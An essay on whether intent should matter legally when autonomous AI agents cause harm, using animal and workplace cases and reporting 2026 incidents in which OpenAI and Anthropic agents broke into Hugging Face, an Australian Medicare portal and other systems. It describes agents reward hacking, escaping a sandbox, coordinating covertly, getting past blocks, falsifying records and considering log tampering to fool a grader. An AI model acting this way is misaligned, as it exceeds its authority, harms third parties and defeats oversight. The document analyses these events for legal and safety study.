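# Whether intent should matter when autonomous AI systems cause harm

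## Basic ideas of intent, fault and strict liability

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with little human direction. Agents write software, deal with customers and place orders. Sometimes they do damage that nobody told them to do, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Afterwards, the developer (the organisation that trains or builds the system) and the deployer (the person or organisation that puts it to work) can often say truthfully that nobody meant harm. This matters more when a prosecutor seeks a prison sentence, which usually requires proof of a person's state of mind, than when a victim seeks compensation, which often does not.

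Lawyers developed the ideas of intent, fault and strict liability long before AI agents existed, partly in cases about animals. Solicitors Journal notes that some commentators compare AI agents to animals, likening a predictable tool to a pet and an agent with broad powers to something more dangerous.

### The ladder of mental states

A crime generally consists of a forbidden act and what Foster (2021), in *Mens Rea*, calls a "mental element" sufficient to warrant punishment. American federal statutes describe that element in many different words and have no uniform definitions. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) explains that federal judges therefore sometimes borrow from a model statute, the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*. The code has four grades of culpability. Suppose that a dog bites a postman and the only thing in doubt is the owner's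 state of mind.

If she set the dog on him, she acted purposely, because the bite was her "conscious object".

Suppose instead that she only wanted to give the dog a run in the yard. The postman was standing at the gate, the dog had bitten everyone who had ever stood there, and she opened the door anyway. She would have been glad if the dog had not bitten him, but she was aware that a bite was "practically certain", so she acted knowingly.

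Recklessness is a lower standard. She knows her dog sometimes snaps at strangers, but she walks it down a crowded street without a muzzle because the muzzle is a nuisance. Under the Code, she is reckless if she consciously disregards a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave.

The negligent owner never thinks about the risk, even though the latch on her gate has been loose for weeks and any sensible person would have seen what could happen. The Code also requires a gross departure from reasonable care here, which is more than a victim has to show in an ordinary civil negligence claim.

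The biggest step in these grades of fault is from negligence to recklessness. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor must show that the owner was actually aware of the risk. If a legislature does not specify which mental state an offence requires, the Code's default is that purpose, knowledge or recklessness is enough, but negligence is not. Proof of a higher grade always satisfies a lower one, so an owner who caused harm on purpose can still be convicted of an offence that requires only recklessness.

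An owner who did nothing wrong ranks below all four. Suppose her dog had always been gentle and the latch was sound, but the dog got out and bit the postman. In California, she would still have to pay. Under section 3342 of the state's Civil Code, which the Los Angeles County Department of Public Health reprints, an owner is liable for a bite in a public place, or to someone lawfully on private property, regardless of whether the dog had been vicious before or the owner knew of it. This is strict liability, a duty to pay for harm without proof of intent or carelessness.

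The word "strict" covers more than one rule, though. In New York, owners are strictly liable if they knew or should have known of their animal's "vicious propensities", as the New York Court of Appeals restated in April 2025. The owner's care stops mattering only once the victim has proved this. Until that decision, a victim who could not prove it had no negligence claim either. The Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Flanders v. Goodfellow* describes how the court restored that claim.

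Criminal law also imposes strict liability, but only for a narrow set of offenses. According to the Congressional Research Service, these typically involve explosives and toxic substances, on the reasoning that anyone who handles such things should expect regulation.

### Intending an act, a result or an injury

"I didn't mean it" can deny three different things, and *Villa v. Derouen*, a 1993 Louisiana case reprinted in CALI's *Intent*, a chapter of a free law casebook, shows how they differ. Michael Derouen, fooling about at work, pointed a cutting torch between the legs of a fellow welder, Eusebio Villa, and released the gas. It ignited and gave Villa second-degree burns. Derouen testified that he had only wanted to get Villa's attention. The jury found no intentional tort (a tort is a civil wrong for which a victim can sue). That ended the case, because without an intentional tort Villa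 could claim only workers' compensation.

The appeal court reversed the verdict. Derouen released the gas deliberately, so he intended the act. The judges held that he had also intended the result, or had been substantially certain of it, because Villa was working under a hood in heavy noise and a puff of gas could get his attention only if he felt it. Nobody claimed that Derouen wanted to burn Villa, but battery, which is harmful or offensive contact with another person, did not require that. The intention "need not be malicious". Derouen and his insurer had to pay $174,307.

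The jurors sent the judge a note asking whether the law required intent to act but not intent to harm, and the judge offered only to reread the instructions. Defence lawyers had told the jurors that they must find an intention to hurt. If people who sat through the whole trial could confuse the two kinds of intent, readers of a company's press statement can hardly be expected to tell them apart.

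Accidental contact is not a battery, however bad the injury. In another Louisiana case, which the *Villa* court discussed, a worker said that a colleague had shot compressed air at him. The open question was whether the colleague did so deliberately or accidentally let the air escape while repairing the compressor.

American civil courts work from the definition of intent in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of tort law. A person intends a consequence if she acts with the purpose of producing it, or acts "knowing that the consequence is substantially certain to result". This covers both purpose and knowledge, the top two rungs of the ladder. The institute's Model Penal Code is narrower, since it uses "intentionally" to mean only "purposely". So the owner who opened her door on the postman intended the bite under civil law, but did not act "intentionally"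 under the Code. She would still have the mental state required for a crime that requires only knowledge.

Malice, in its everyday sense, is a wish to injure, and "no malice" denies only that wish. Nearly every owner on the ladder could honestly say they had no malice. Even the owner who set her dog on the postman could say so, if she had nothing against him and used the bite to get him off the porch. Similarly, when an AI agent enters computer systems without authority because doing so helps it finish a task, perhaps nobody wished the victim any harm, but that does not settle what the people involved planned, knew or were prepared to risk.

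Lawyers sometimes use "malice" in a much wider sense that doesn't require wanting anyone dead. The leading California example is *People v. Knoller*. In January 2001, two large Presa Canario dogs killed Diane Whipple in the hallway of her San Francisco apartment building. Prosecutors charged one of the dogs' owners, Marjorie Knoller, with second-degree murder, which required malice. The California Supreme Court held that malice is implied when a person knows that her conduct endangers another's life and acts with "conscious disregard for life".

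They reached that test by rejecting one as too strict and another as too lenient. The trial judge had required proof that Knoller knew death was highly probable, while an intermediate court had required only awareness of a risk of serious injury.

Knoller testified that nobody could have anticipated the attack. The evidence against her included about thirty earlier incidents in which the dogs had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs. A veterinarian had warned her in writing that they would be "a liability in any household", and she had admitted in a letter that she was not strong enough to handle the larger one. Courts cannot directly observe what a person knew, so they infer it from what she had seen, read and written.

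### What legal responses are for

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) says civil claims for injury serve to compensate the victim, deter harmful conduct and punish. Criminal convictions add public condemnation, an official finding that someone did wrong. People care about this condemnation apart from any penalty. In *Villa*, the jury heard that a verdict for the burned man would make his workmate a criminal, and the appeal judges said this was one of the things that had misled the jury.

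Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened more than twenty members of the country's legal community to discuss AI agents, and they settled on a similar list. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) gives accountability, compensation and deterrence as reasons to impose liability, and the wish to encourage innovation as a reason against it.

Intent matters more to punishment than to compensation. Compensation is based on the victim's loss. If a driver does $3,000 of damage to a fence, the repair costs $3,000 whether the driver was furious, drunk or looking at a phone. Someone has to pay for it, and the driver is usually a better choice than the fence's owner. Punishment depends on what the wrongdoer deserves, and most people think that someone who chose to cause harm, or who saw the danger and went ahead, deserves worse than someone who failed to notice it.

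Knoller's sentences show how much a legal finding about a defendant's state of mind can change the punishment for the same death. She received four years for involuntary manslaughter. After the Supreme Court corrected the test for malice, another judge reinstated the murder conviction and sentenced her to fifteen years to life, as the ABA Journal's *Ex-Lawyer Sentenced to 15 Years to Life in Dog Mauling* reported.

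The division has exceptions. Villa needed an intentional tort to recover anything beyond workers' compensation, so intent decided what the victim could recover. Civil courts can also award punitive damages, which are added to compensation for the victim's loss to punish a defendant who behaved particularly badly. The Congressional Research Service notes that these are more likely after an intentional tort.

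Victims do not always recover when intent is irrelevant to liability. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement that Lavy, Munden and colleagues prepared for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, addresses harms that nobody caused deliberately and relies largely on negligence. Strict liability for defective products probably applies only in narrow circumstances, chiefly where AI is part of a physical product. Outside those circumstances, if nobody was at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", a phrase quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), which means that the victim bears the loss. An English company facing a civil claim may therefore have a complete answer if nobody was careless, but lack of intent alone is a weak answer.

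### Civil and criminal liability

In a criminal case, the state prosecutes an accused person, who can face prison, a fine and a criminal record. In a civil case, one private party sues another, usually for money. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a civil claimant needs only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. *An Introduction to American Tort Law* says that tort law, with one exception, does not aim to punish.

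One event can lead to both criminal and civil cases. CALI's *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law* gives the example of a driver who causes serious harm and then faces a prosecution and a separate negligence suit, under different rules. The driver could be acquitted but still have been careless, and would not become a criminal by losing the suit. Likewise, when a company's AI agent does damage, a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges settles little about who should pay.

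### Whose state of mind

In the dog example, only the owner's state of mind was worth examining. With an AI agent, one firm may build the underlying model, another may provide the tools, and a third may deploy the agent for a customer. A lawyer looking for intent, knowledge or recklessness then has four places to look.

As Solicitors Journal explains, only a legal person, such as a human being or a company, can hold legally relevant intent, and in most countries AI agents are not legal persons. Courts instead consider the intent of the people behind the software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had made deals at about 250 times the market rate, and Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose mistake counted. The majority chose the programmer's state of mind when writing the code. That approach suited software that followed fixed rules, but it fits AI agents badly because developers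 do not write down the steps an agent will take. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) describes this as an erosion of the link between human intent and what the system does.

The relevant state of mind could also be that of a member of staff, such as the engineer who read a worrying test result or the manager who approved the launch anyway. It could also be the company's. The Penal Code's definition of "person" includes a corporation "where relevant", but a corporation has no mind except through the people in it. Treating an employee's knowledge as the company's own is called attribution. The user's state of mind could matter too, since the user may have given the agent a harmful instruction or ignored a warning. Under English law, for example, a chatbot's false statement could amount to deceit only if the developer or user intended the falsehood or was reckless about the truth, and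 also intended someone to believe it.

Very few of the claims open to a prosecutor or a victim require a wish to injure.

| Kind of claim | Who brings it | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| Crime of purpose | The state | A conscious aim to cause the result |
| Crime with no stated mental element, under the Model Penal Code | The state | Recklessness or higher |
| Murder by implied malice, in California | The state | Conscious disregard for life |
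| Strict liability offence | The state | None |
| Battery | The victim | Purpose to make contact, or substantial certainty of it |
| Deceit, in England | The victim | Intent or recklessness about the falsehood, and intent that someone believe it |
| Negligence | The victim | None; the test is whether conduct fell short of reasonable care |
| Product liability | The victim | Generally none; the test is whether the product was defective |
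| Dog bite, in California | The victim | None |
| Punitive damages, on top of another claim | The victim | Varies; particularly bad conduct, often intentional |

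## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and what their makers said about intent

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its newest models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems built from flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. For each problem, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Some of the problems may have no solution, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them.

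OpenAI wanted to find the upper limit of what the models could do, so it made them less likely to refuse hacking requests and ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet connection, to keep the agents away from outside systems.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. But by 8 July, some agents that were stuck had found a way to leave messages for one another, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026). They shared discoveries, divided up the work and looked for help outside OpenAI. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, using login details left exposed online and software flaws that nobody had reported. Before Hugging Face shut them out two days later, the agents had run commands on dozens of its servers and taken a limited amount of private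 data. Some also copied private test data into a public dataset.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous agent system that had carried out the intrusion from start to finish, leaving more than 17,000 recorded events. The company referred to an "attacker" and guessed that somebody had either bypassed the protections on a commercial model or used a model without any. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and said it had found no tampering with its public models.

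Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) admitted that the agents were its own. It said truthfully that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but according to dates it gave in August, its alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July. Agents had meanwhile spent most of a week moving through OpenAI's own network. These dates fit what people familiar with the investigation told Reuters. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) relays their account that OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had heard about the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had also missed several earlier warning signs.

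OpenAI also changed its explanation of the motive. In July it said the agents broke in to get the test's answers. By August it had found that most of the agents already had the answers.

### Reward hacking

OpenAI now says a main cause of the break-in was reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not want. In a well-known example, a program playing a boat-racing video game earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it learned to hit the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race.

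Developers train models partly by letting them attempt tasks and strengthening whatever behaviour scores well, even if it is cheating. OpenAI found that it had rewarded cheating in a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the break-in. In one case, it had asked an agent to recreate a software package. The agent found a flaw in its testing interface, copied the original package through it and received a high reward. In the reasoning it wrote out as it worked, the agent had briefly considered whether the copying was allowed and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine."

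The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also trying to score well. They had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the problems. But some had read a paper about ExploitGym online and concluded that a grader would also check how they had got each flag. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days to try to satisfy that check. OpenAI's own version of the grader did not include the check, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

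Impossible problems made this worse because the agents rarely gave up. Of the problems they discussed with one another during the break-in, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. All of this could happen without anyone at OpenAI wanting a break-in, but OpenAI chose the problems and the scoring, and its training had rewarded similar cheating before.

The best outside evidence on the agents' reasoning comes from three researchers whom OpenAI invited to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that agents recognised it as out of scope and unethical but joined in anyway.

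The researchers had substantial but limited access. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with them. They spent six days at its offices. They took no payment but used OpenAI's models for the analysis free of charge, a benefit they valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. One of those notes concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model.

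A more worrying limit is that the researchers relied on AI agents to do most of the reading. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and the agents reading them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the break-in. These agents made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, so the researchers warn that their account of the agents' reasoning may be too charitable. The researchers could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents themselves had falsified, although every case the researchers found was a small test. They could not question the main research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

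The main finding probably still holds, because OpenAI itself published similar passages. One agent, considering the attack, wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and then "Yet goal solution." The researchers' seven questions covered the models, their instructions, their behaviour and the test, but not what OpenAI's staff had known, which a court would want to find out first.

### Break-ins without a hacking test

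The agent that entered an Australian government portal on 18 June had been given a research task, unlike the Hugging Face agents, which OpenAI had asked to hack something. The fullest account comes from the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) on 24 September. Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI's research team had been using an internal model for online research into public spending on medicine. The agent came to a portal with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The portal blocked it repeatedly, but it found a way round the blocks, opened public and non-public files, and wrote files of its own to an internal server.

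Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, called the impact of the breach "relatively minor" and said the agent had reached aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data. OpenAI told the government only on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event, in an email to a public mailbox. Albanese set up a taskforce and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence.

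OpenAI apologised in writing on 28 September, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before a parliamentary committee on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reported that the company also conceded at the hearing that it had botched its handling of the incident. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified Australia about a sixth government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

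Outside researchers have found more cases. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had used a German wiki as a message board, and that when moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. The agents stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site. The researchers took this as a sign that employees had found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI apparently chose not to disclose the episode. Two days later, Nolan (2026) reported further cases in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*.

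Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began reviewing its own hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, and by the end of the month had disclosed three incidents at outside organisations. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one model got into a working database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned roughly 9,000 targets. In September, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth incident.

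Anthropic distinguished its case from OpenAI's. Horne (2026) explains in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* that OpenAI's models had used an unknown software flaw to get out of their sandbox, whereas Anthropic blamed a containment failure, apparently because people had not sealed the tests properly. That explanation puts more of the blame on the staff who set up the tests than on the model.

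The best example from ordinary use is an Australian case reported in Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). A man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class, and it found a flaw in the gym's booking system and reserved places months beyond the normal limit. He then asked it to move him up a waiting list, and it removed a stranger from the list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, added that the assistant could not undo the removal.

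Losing a place on a gym's waiting list is a very small harm. But this agent was working for a customer, outside any laboratory test, and it used a power nobody had given it because that got the job done. The man who deployed it had asked only for a better place on the list.

### What the companies said

Most of the companies' statements about these incidents describe the event or the model rather than the people in charge, which is more careful than claiming that nobody meant any harm. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Anthropic said that Claude had "gained unauthorized access" (CBS News, *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*).

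| Date (2026) | Speaker | Words | Whom or what they describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | "unprecedented cyber incident" | The event |
| 21 July | OpenAI | "hyperfocused" | The models |
| 21 July | OpenAI | "intentionally not enabled" | The company's decision to leave safeguards off |
| 21 July | Altman, quoted by Fatimah | "a significant security incident" | The event |
| Late July | Anthropic, quoted by CBS News | "gained unauthorized access" | The model |
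| Late July | Anthropic, quoted by Horne | "fall short of ideal behavior" | The model |
| 26 August | OpenAI | "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" | The models' actions |
| 26 August | OpenAI | "unintended internet access" | The models' access, compared with what staff had planned |
| 26 August | OpenAI | "dangerous actions that no human directed" | People, including staff |
| 28 September | OpenAI | "in ways they were not authorised to" | The models, and the permission they lacked |
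| 28 September | OpenAI | "malicious or unintentional" | AI behaviour in general |
| 6 October | Kwon, quoted by Bot Mutiny | "in ways they were not directed to" | The models, and the instructions people gave them |

None of these phrases explicitly denies malice. "No human directed" comes closest to a claim about people's mental states, but the claim is narrow. If nobody told the agents to break in, then probably nobody at OpenAI acted with the purpose of breaking in, which is the most culpable mental state. That doesn't rule out recklessness, since the owner of the unmuzzled dog could be reckless without ever directing it to bite anyone.

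OpenAI's phrase "malicious or unintentional" causes a similar problem. OpenAI was writing about how developers and governments should deal with both kinds of AI behaviour, and the phrase is adequate for roughly sorting incidents. But it leaves out nearly everything a lawyer would ask about fault, because "unintentional" covers recklessness, negligence and blameless accident alike.

The July statement uses the word "intentionally" to describe the company's conduct. OpenAI's staff chose to run the test without the usual safeguards because, they said, they were testing hacking ability. Choosing to leave the safeguards off is very different from choosing the break-in. The judges in *Villa v. Derouen*, the cutting-torch case, could find intent despite a similar difference because Derouen had at least been substantially certain of the result. Nobody has published evidence that anyone at OpenAI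 was certain of a break-in.

The word "unprecedented" could help a company argue that no reasonable person would have expected the harm. It also works as a boast, and OpenAI's next words were about "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". The scale of the break-in may well have been new, but models had escaped before. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* noted that only the day before, OpenAI had described a different model that escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

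Journalists and officials chose some of the gentler words themselves. Alspach wrote of "unintended access" in Anthropic's case, and an Axios reporter called the Hugging Face break-in an "accidental hack". The Australian Signals Directorate wrote that the gym agent had done its task "in an unintended way". Each phrase means that what happened was not what some person had wanted. Whether an agent can itself intend anything is a separate dispute.

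### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Journalists also supplied the harshest word, "rogue", which does not appear in OpenAI's blog post. Fatimah's article for the German broadcaster DW begins by reporting that OpenAI "said" its models went rogue, and Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* attributes the same admission to the post. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport collected other alarmed coverage, including an Associated Press article that mentioned *The Terminator*.

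Several experts objected. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, said in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* that the models "didn't develop their own agenda". He blamed the people who had built a test that measured success by reaching an objective, relaxed the security controls and underestimated the model. He compared the test to asking a dog to fetch a ball with the garden gate open. If the easiest ball to find is in the park down the road, the dog will go there, and nobody would call it rogue. Daniel Hulme, who runs the AI safety company Conscium, went further and said that models have no intent at all and that only the people who train them do.

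Others criticised the test without discussing motive. The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper told Scientific American that it appeared "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored". Marius Hobbhahn, who also works on AI safety, said, "You're building the AI. You have to be able to contain it."

OpenAI's August account supports these critics on one point, that the test conditions strongly affected the model's behavior. After the break-in, its researchers measured how often a model would attack surrounding systems while working on ExploitGym. When they gave the model the standing instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT, that rate could fall by a factor of more than 100.

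The case for calling the models misaligned, meaning that they pursued something other than what people wanted from them, is that they disobeyed their instructions. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were clearly told to use one particular flaw in each program and warned that any other method would fail. The agents went to great lengths to get round that restriction, and one noted in its reasoning that "we've diverged". At least 20% of the agents sampled showed clear interest in tampering with their own records to hide the cheating from the grader. An agent that took the task literally would have stayed inside the test and failed, which counts against Buckley's explanation that people had underestimated how literally the model would pursue its task.

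Some agents under the same conditions refused. One read about the attack on the message board and wrote that it was "clearly unethical. We won't." These refusals would be hard to explain if the test alone caused the break-in. So would the behavior of the gym assistant and of the Medicare agent, which nobody had given a hacking problem.

"Rogue" is a poor word for these agents because it suggests they had plans of their own, when they were mostly trying to score well on a test. "Misaligned" fits the evidence better. It is also compatible with everything the critics said about the test, since a model can behave badly in a test that is also poorly secured. OpenAI blamed both the model's behavior and the test's security.

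The reassuring version is not clearly better for the company's legal position. A developer whose model surprised everyone can at least argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. If the model instead behaved predictably, like Buckley's dog, the developer is in the position of the person who left the gate open and has to explain why.

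## How victims and the public judge harm that nobody intended

### Hugging Face asks for records instead of damages

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, met OpenAI executives within days of the company's admission that its agents had broken in. On 25 July he posted two requests on X (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). He asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces, the step-by-step records of what they did, so that researchers could study them. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power for Hugging Face users to build cyber defences with. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, described this as an invoice and reported two days later that OpenAI had agreed to neither request.

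On 31 July, Delangue said that his company would not take legal action "at this time", but he wanted a way to hold companies "accountable" when their mistakes lead to cyberattacks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026).

In a television interview on 2 August (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026), he attributed the break-in to engineers, who "can make mistakes sometimes". He compared the agents to a dishwasher. Nobody checks every step of the wash, but someone who puts in the wrong product will have a problem. When asked whether the break-in was a crime, he avoided the question and said that Hugging Face had gone to the authorities because it had to. But he also said that cyberattacks "need to stay illegal", because otherwise everyone would constantly face attacks by agents whose makers were not held accountable.

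Delangue thought that the engineers meant no harm but that their employer should still answer for the damage, and these views are consistent. He also hadn't fully made up his mind. One reason he gave for wanting the traces was to learn whether the mistake lay with a person, the surrounding system or the AI.

Delangue was less generous about OpenAI's monitoring. He said that constantly watching agents' logs sounded like "101 of agent monitoring" and that he was "not really sure" why any leading AI company would fail to do it (Forlini, 2026, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*). OpenAI staff had just told a security conference several times that the agents acted in a way the company "did not intend", but this did not answer Delangue's complaint, which was about carelessness.

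### Australia and the twelve-week delay

Anthony Albanese called the breach of the Medicare statistics portal "obviously unacceptable" (ABC News, *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says*, 2026). He was also angry about how long OpenAI had taken to tell him. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and another 30 to notify the government, according to Stone's *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (2026).

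The 30-day delay is harder to excuse. Nobody at OpenAI had planned for an agent to enter the portal, but people there knew about it for a month and chose to wait, so a lack of intent is no defence for the delay. OpenAI's Jason Kwon told parliament that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Kwon was also asked why the warning went to a public mailbox. He said staff had seen the matter as technical and wanted to reach "the technical counterparties". Stone does not find this persuasive, because OpenAI had roughly 75 employees in Australia and a lobbying firm on retainer, and it had no trouble reaching ministers' offices when it wanted something.

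The government caused some of the delay itself. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at 2.42 am on 10 September. Staff there first saw it almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office took nine days to hear of it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that Kwon agreed at the hearing with the suggestion that the government might never have known without that email.

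The victim therefore depended on OpenAI, the company responsible, for much of what it knew, and OpenAI's account changed. In the September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. By the end of the month, OpenAI was listing credentials among the things the model had retrieved, in a statement that *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes. OpenAI may have learned more in between, but the change still illustrates Stone's complaint that AI companies hold almost all the evidence a victim needs.

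Stone also tried to find out what the response had cost Australia in staff time, outside help and postponed work, but nobody could tell him. OpenAI, by contrast, said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing its agents' past activity. Stone argues that if officials put off other work to investigate, taxpayers are partly paying for someone else's research.

OpenAI offered an apology, a task force based in Australia, and credits from a $1 billion fund that subsidises the protection of essential services, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Kwon also promised to notify victims immediately in future. OpenAI's written apology was mostly about the aftermath: "We should have handled our response better."

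The government began moving sensitive Medicare data to new platforms and is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The government's inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, has a chapter on criminal offences. Ministers said they would pursue criminal charges if possible, though they had not yet worked out who was legally responsible. In the same week, Albanese described OpenAI as "constructive and open".

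### Why a victim may forgive

Albanese had reasons to be polite. As Pearlman (2026) points out in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, his government wants American AI companies to invest in Australia. Hugging Face has commercial ties too, since it hosts models from across the industry, including some of OpenAI's.

A lawsuit might also have cost Hugging Face more in legal fees than a court would have awarded, since its losses seem to have been small and the case could have taken years. The $100 million request had little to do with those losses. It was closer to asking those responsible for the harm to fund safety improvements that would benefit everyone.

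Hugging Face's CEO, Delangue, isn't suing OpenAI over the hack, but he has used it on television to argue for more support for open models, which anyone can download and run. He described how commercial AI tools refused to process the code when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, so the company used an open model instead, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). A victim in his position can gain more from publicity than from a lawsuit.

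Delangue's first request was for the traces, and he wanted everyone to have them. An American court can order a defendant to hand over documents, but the process is slow, and the other side often has to keep them secret. OpenAI later let Wijk, Greenblatt and Cotra read many transcripts, which partly met his request, but it didn't release the records to everyone.

TechSpot describes Delangue as treating the break-in more as a problem for the whole field than as one company's failure. Some security researchers disagreed because they thought OpenAI had set up its test badly. If they are right, his generosity burdens others, because it spreads one firm's responsibility across the industry.

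Delangue could give up only his own company's claim. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. During the Hugging Face incident, the agents also broke into four other services. Neither those services nor the people whose private data the agents took had any say in his decision. Some victims did not know they had anything to forgive. Libatique (2026), in *Vendor AI breaches test how cyber notification clauses work in practice*, reports that an agent entered a New South Wales government department's systems in June and that the department did not hear of it until October. A victim's forgiveness also does not prevent criminal charges.

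### Experiments on blame

Psychologists have tested how much a lack of intent softens people's judgments. Fiery Cushman's *Crime and Punishment* (2008) reports four experiments with short stories that varied what a person wanted, what she believed and what happened. In one story, which is close to the *Villa* case, Jenny is welding two pieces of metal with a partner in a sculpture class. In some versions she wants to burn her partner's hand, and in others she wants only to finish the weld. The versions also vary in whether she believes the weld will burn him and whether it does.

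People's judgments of how wrong Jenny's action was depended mainly on her state of mind. Their judgments of how much blame or punishment she deserved also depended on whether she had caused a burn. Cushman concluded that people use two processes. In one, they start from an action and consider the mind behind it, and in the other, they start from the harm and look for whoever caused it.

This helps to explain why "we did not intend it" so often fails to satisfy people. The statement addresses the first process and leaves the second alone. The Medicare agent had earlier tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. Its state of mind, if it had one, was presumably the same both times, and so was that of OpenAI's staff. Yet the public anger was about Medicare, where the agent succeeded. (Australians are also fond of Medicare, so this is hardly a clean experiment.)

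Cushman also found that people blamed a would-be killer less if the intended victim died from an unrelated cause than if the victim survived. Apparently, once people had found another cause for the death, they paid less attention to the person who had attempted the killing. People might likewise blame a company less if its AI agent looks like an independent culprit, although Cushman did not test this, and an agent that a company built and ran is not an unrelated cause.

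César Hidalgo and colleagues compared judgments of people and machines in *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021). They wrote dozens of scenarios and randomly assigned American participants to read each one with either a human or a machine in the main role. In one, a tsunami is approaching a town, and a politician or an algorithm can either save half the residents for certain or take a 50% chance of saving everybody. When the gamble failed, participants judged the politician much more kindly than the algorithm.

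Hidalgo and colleagues summarised the pattern by saying that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes, though this is only a tendency. Participants were often harsher on the machine when someone got hurt in an accident, and harsher on the human when the action was unfair. If the tendency holds for AI agents, people will judge an agent by the damage it causes, and good intentions will do little for its reputation but more for its engineers'.

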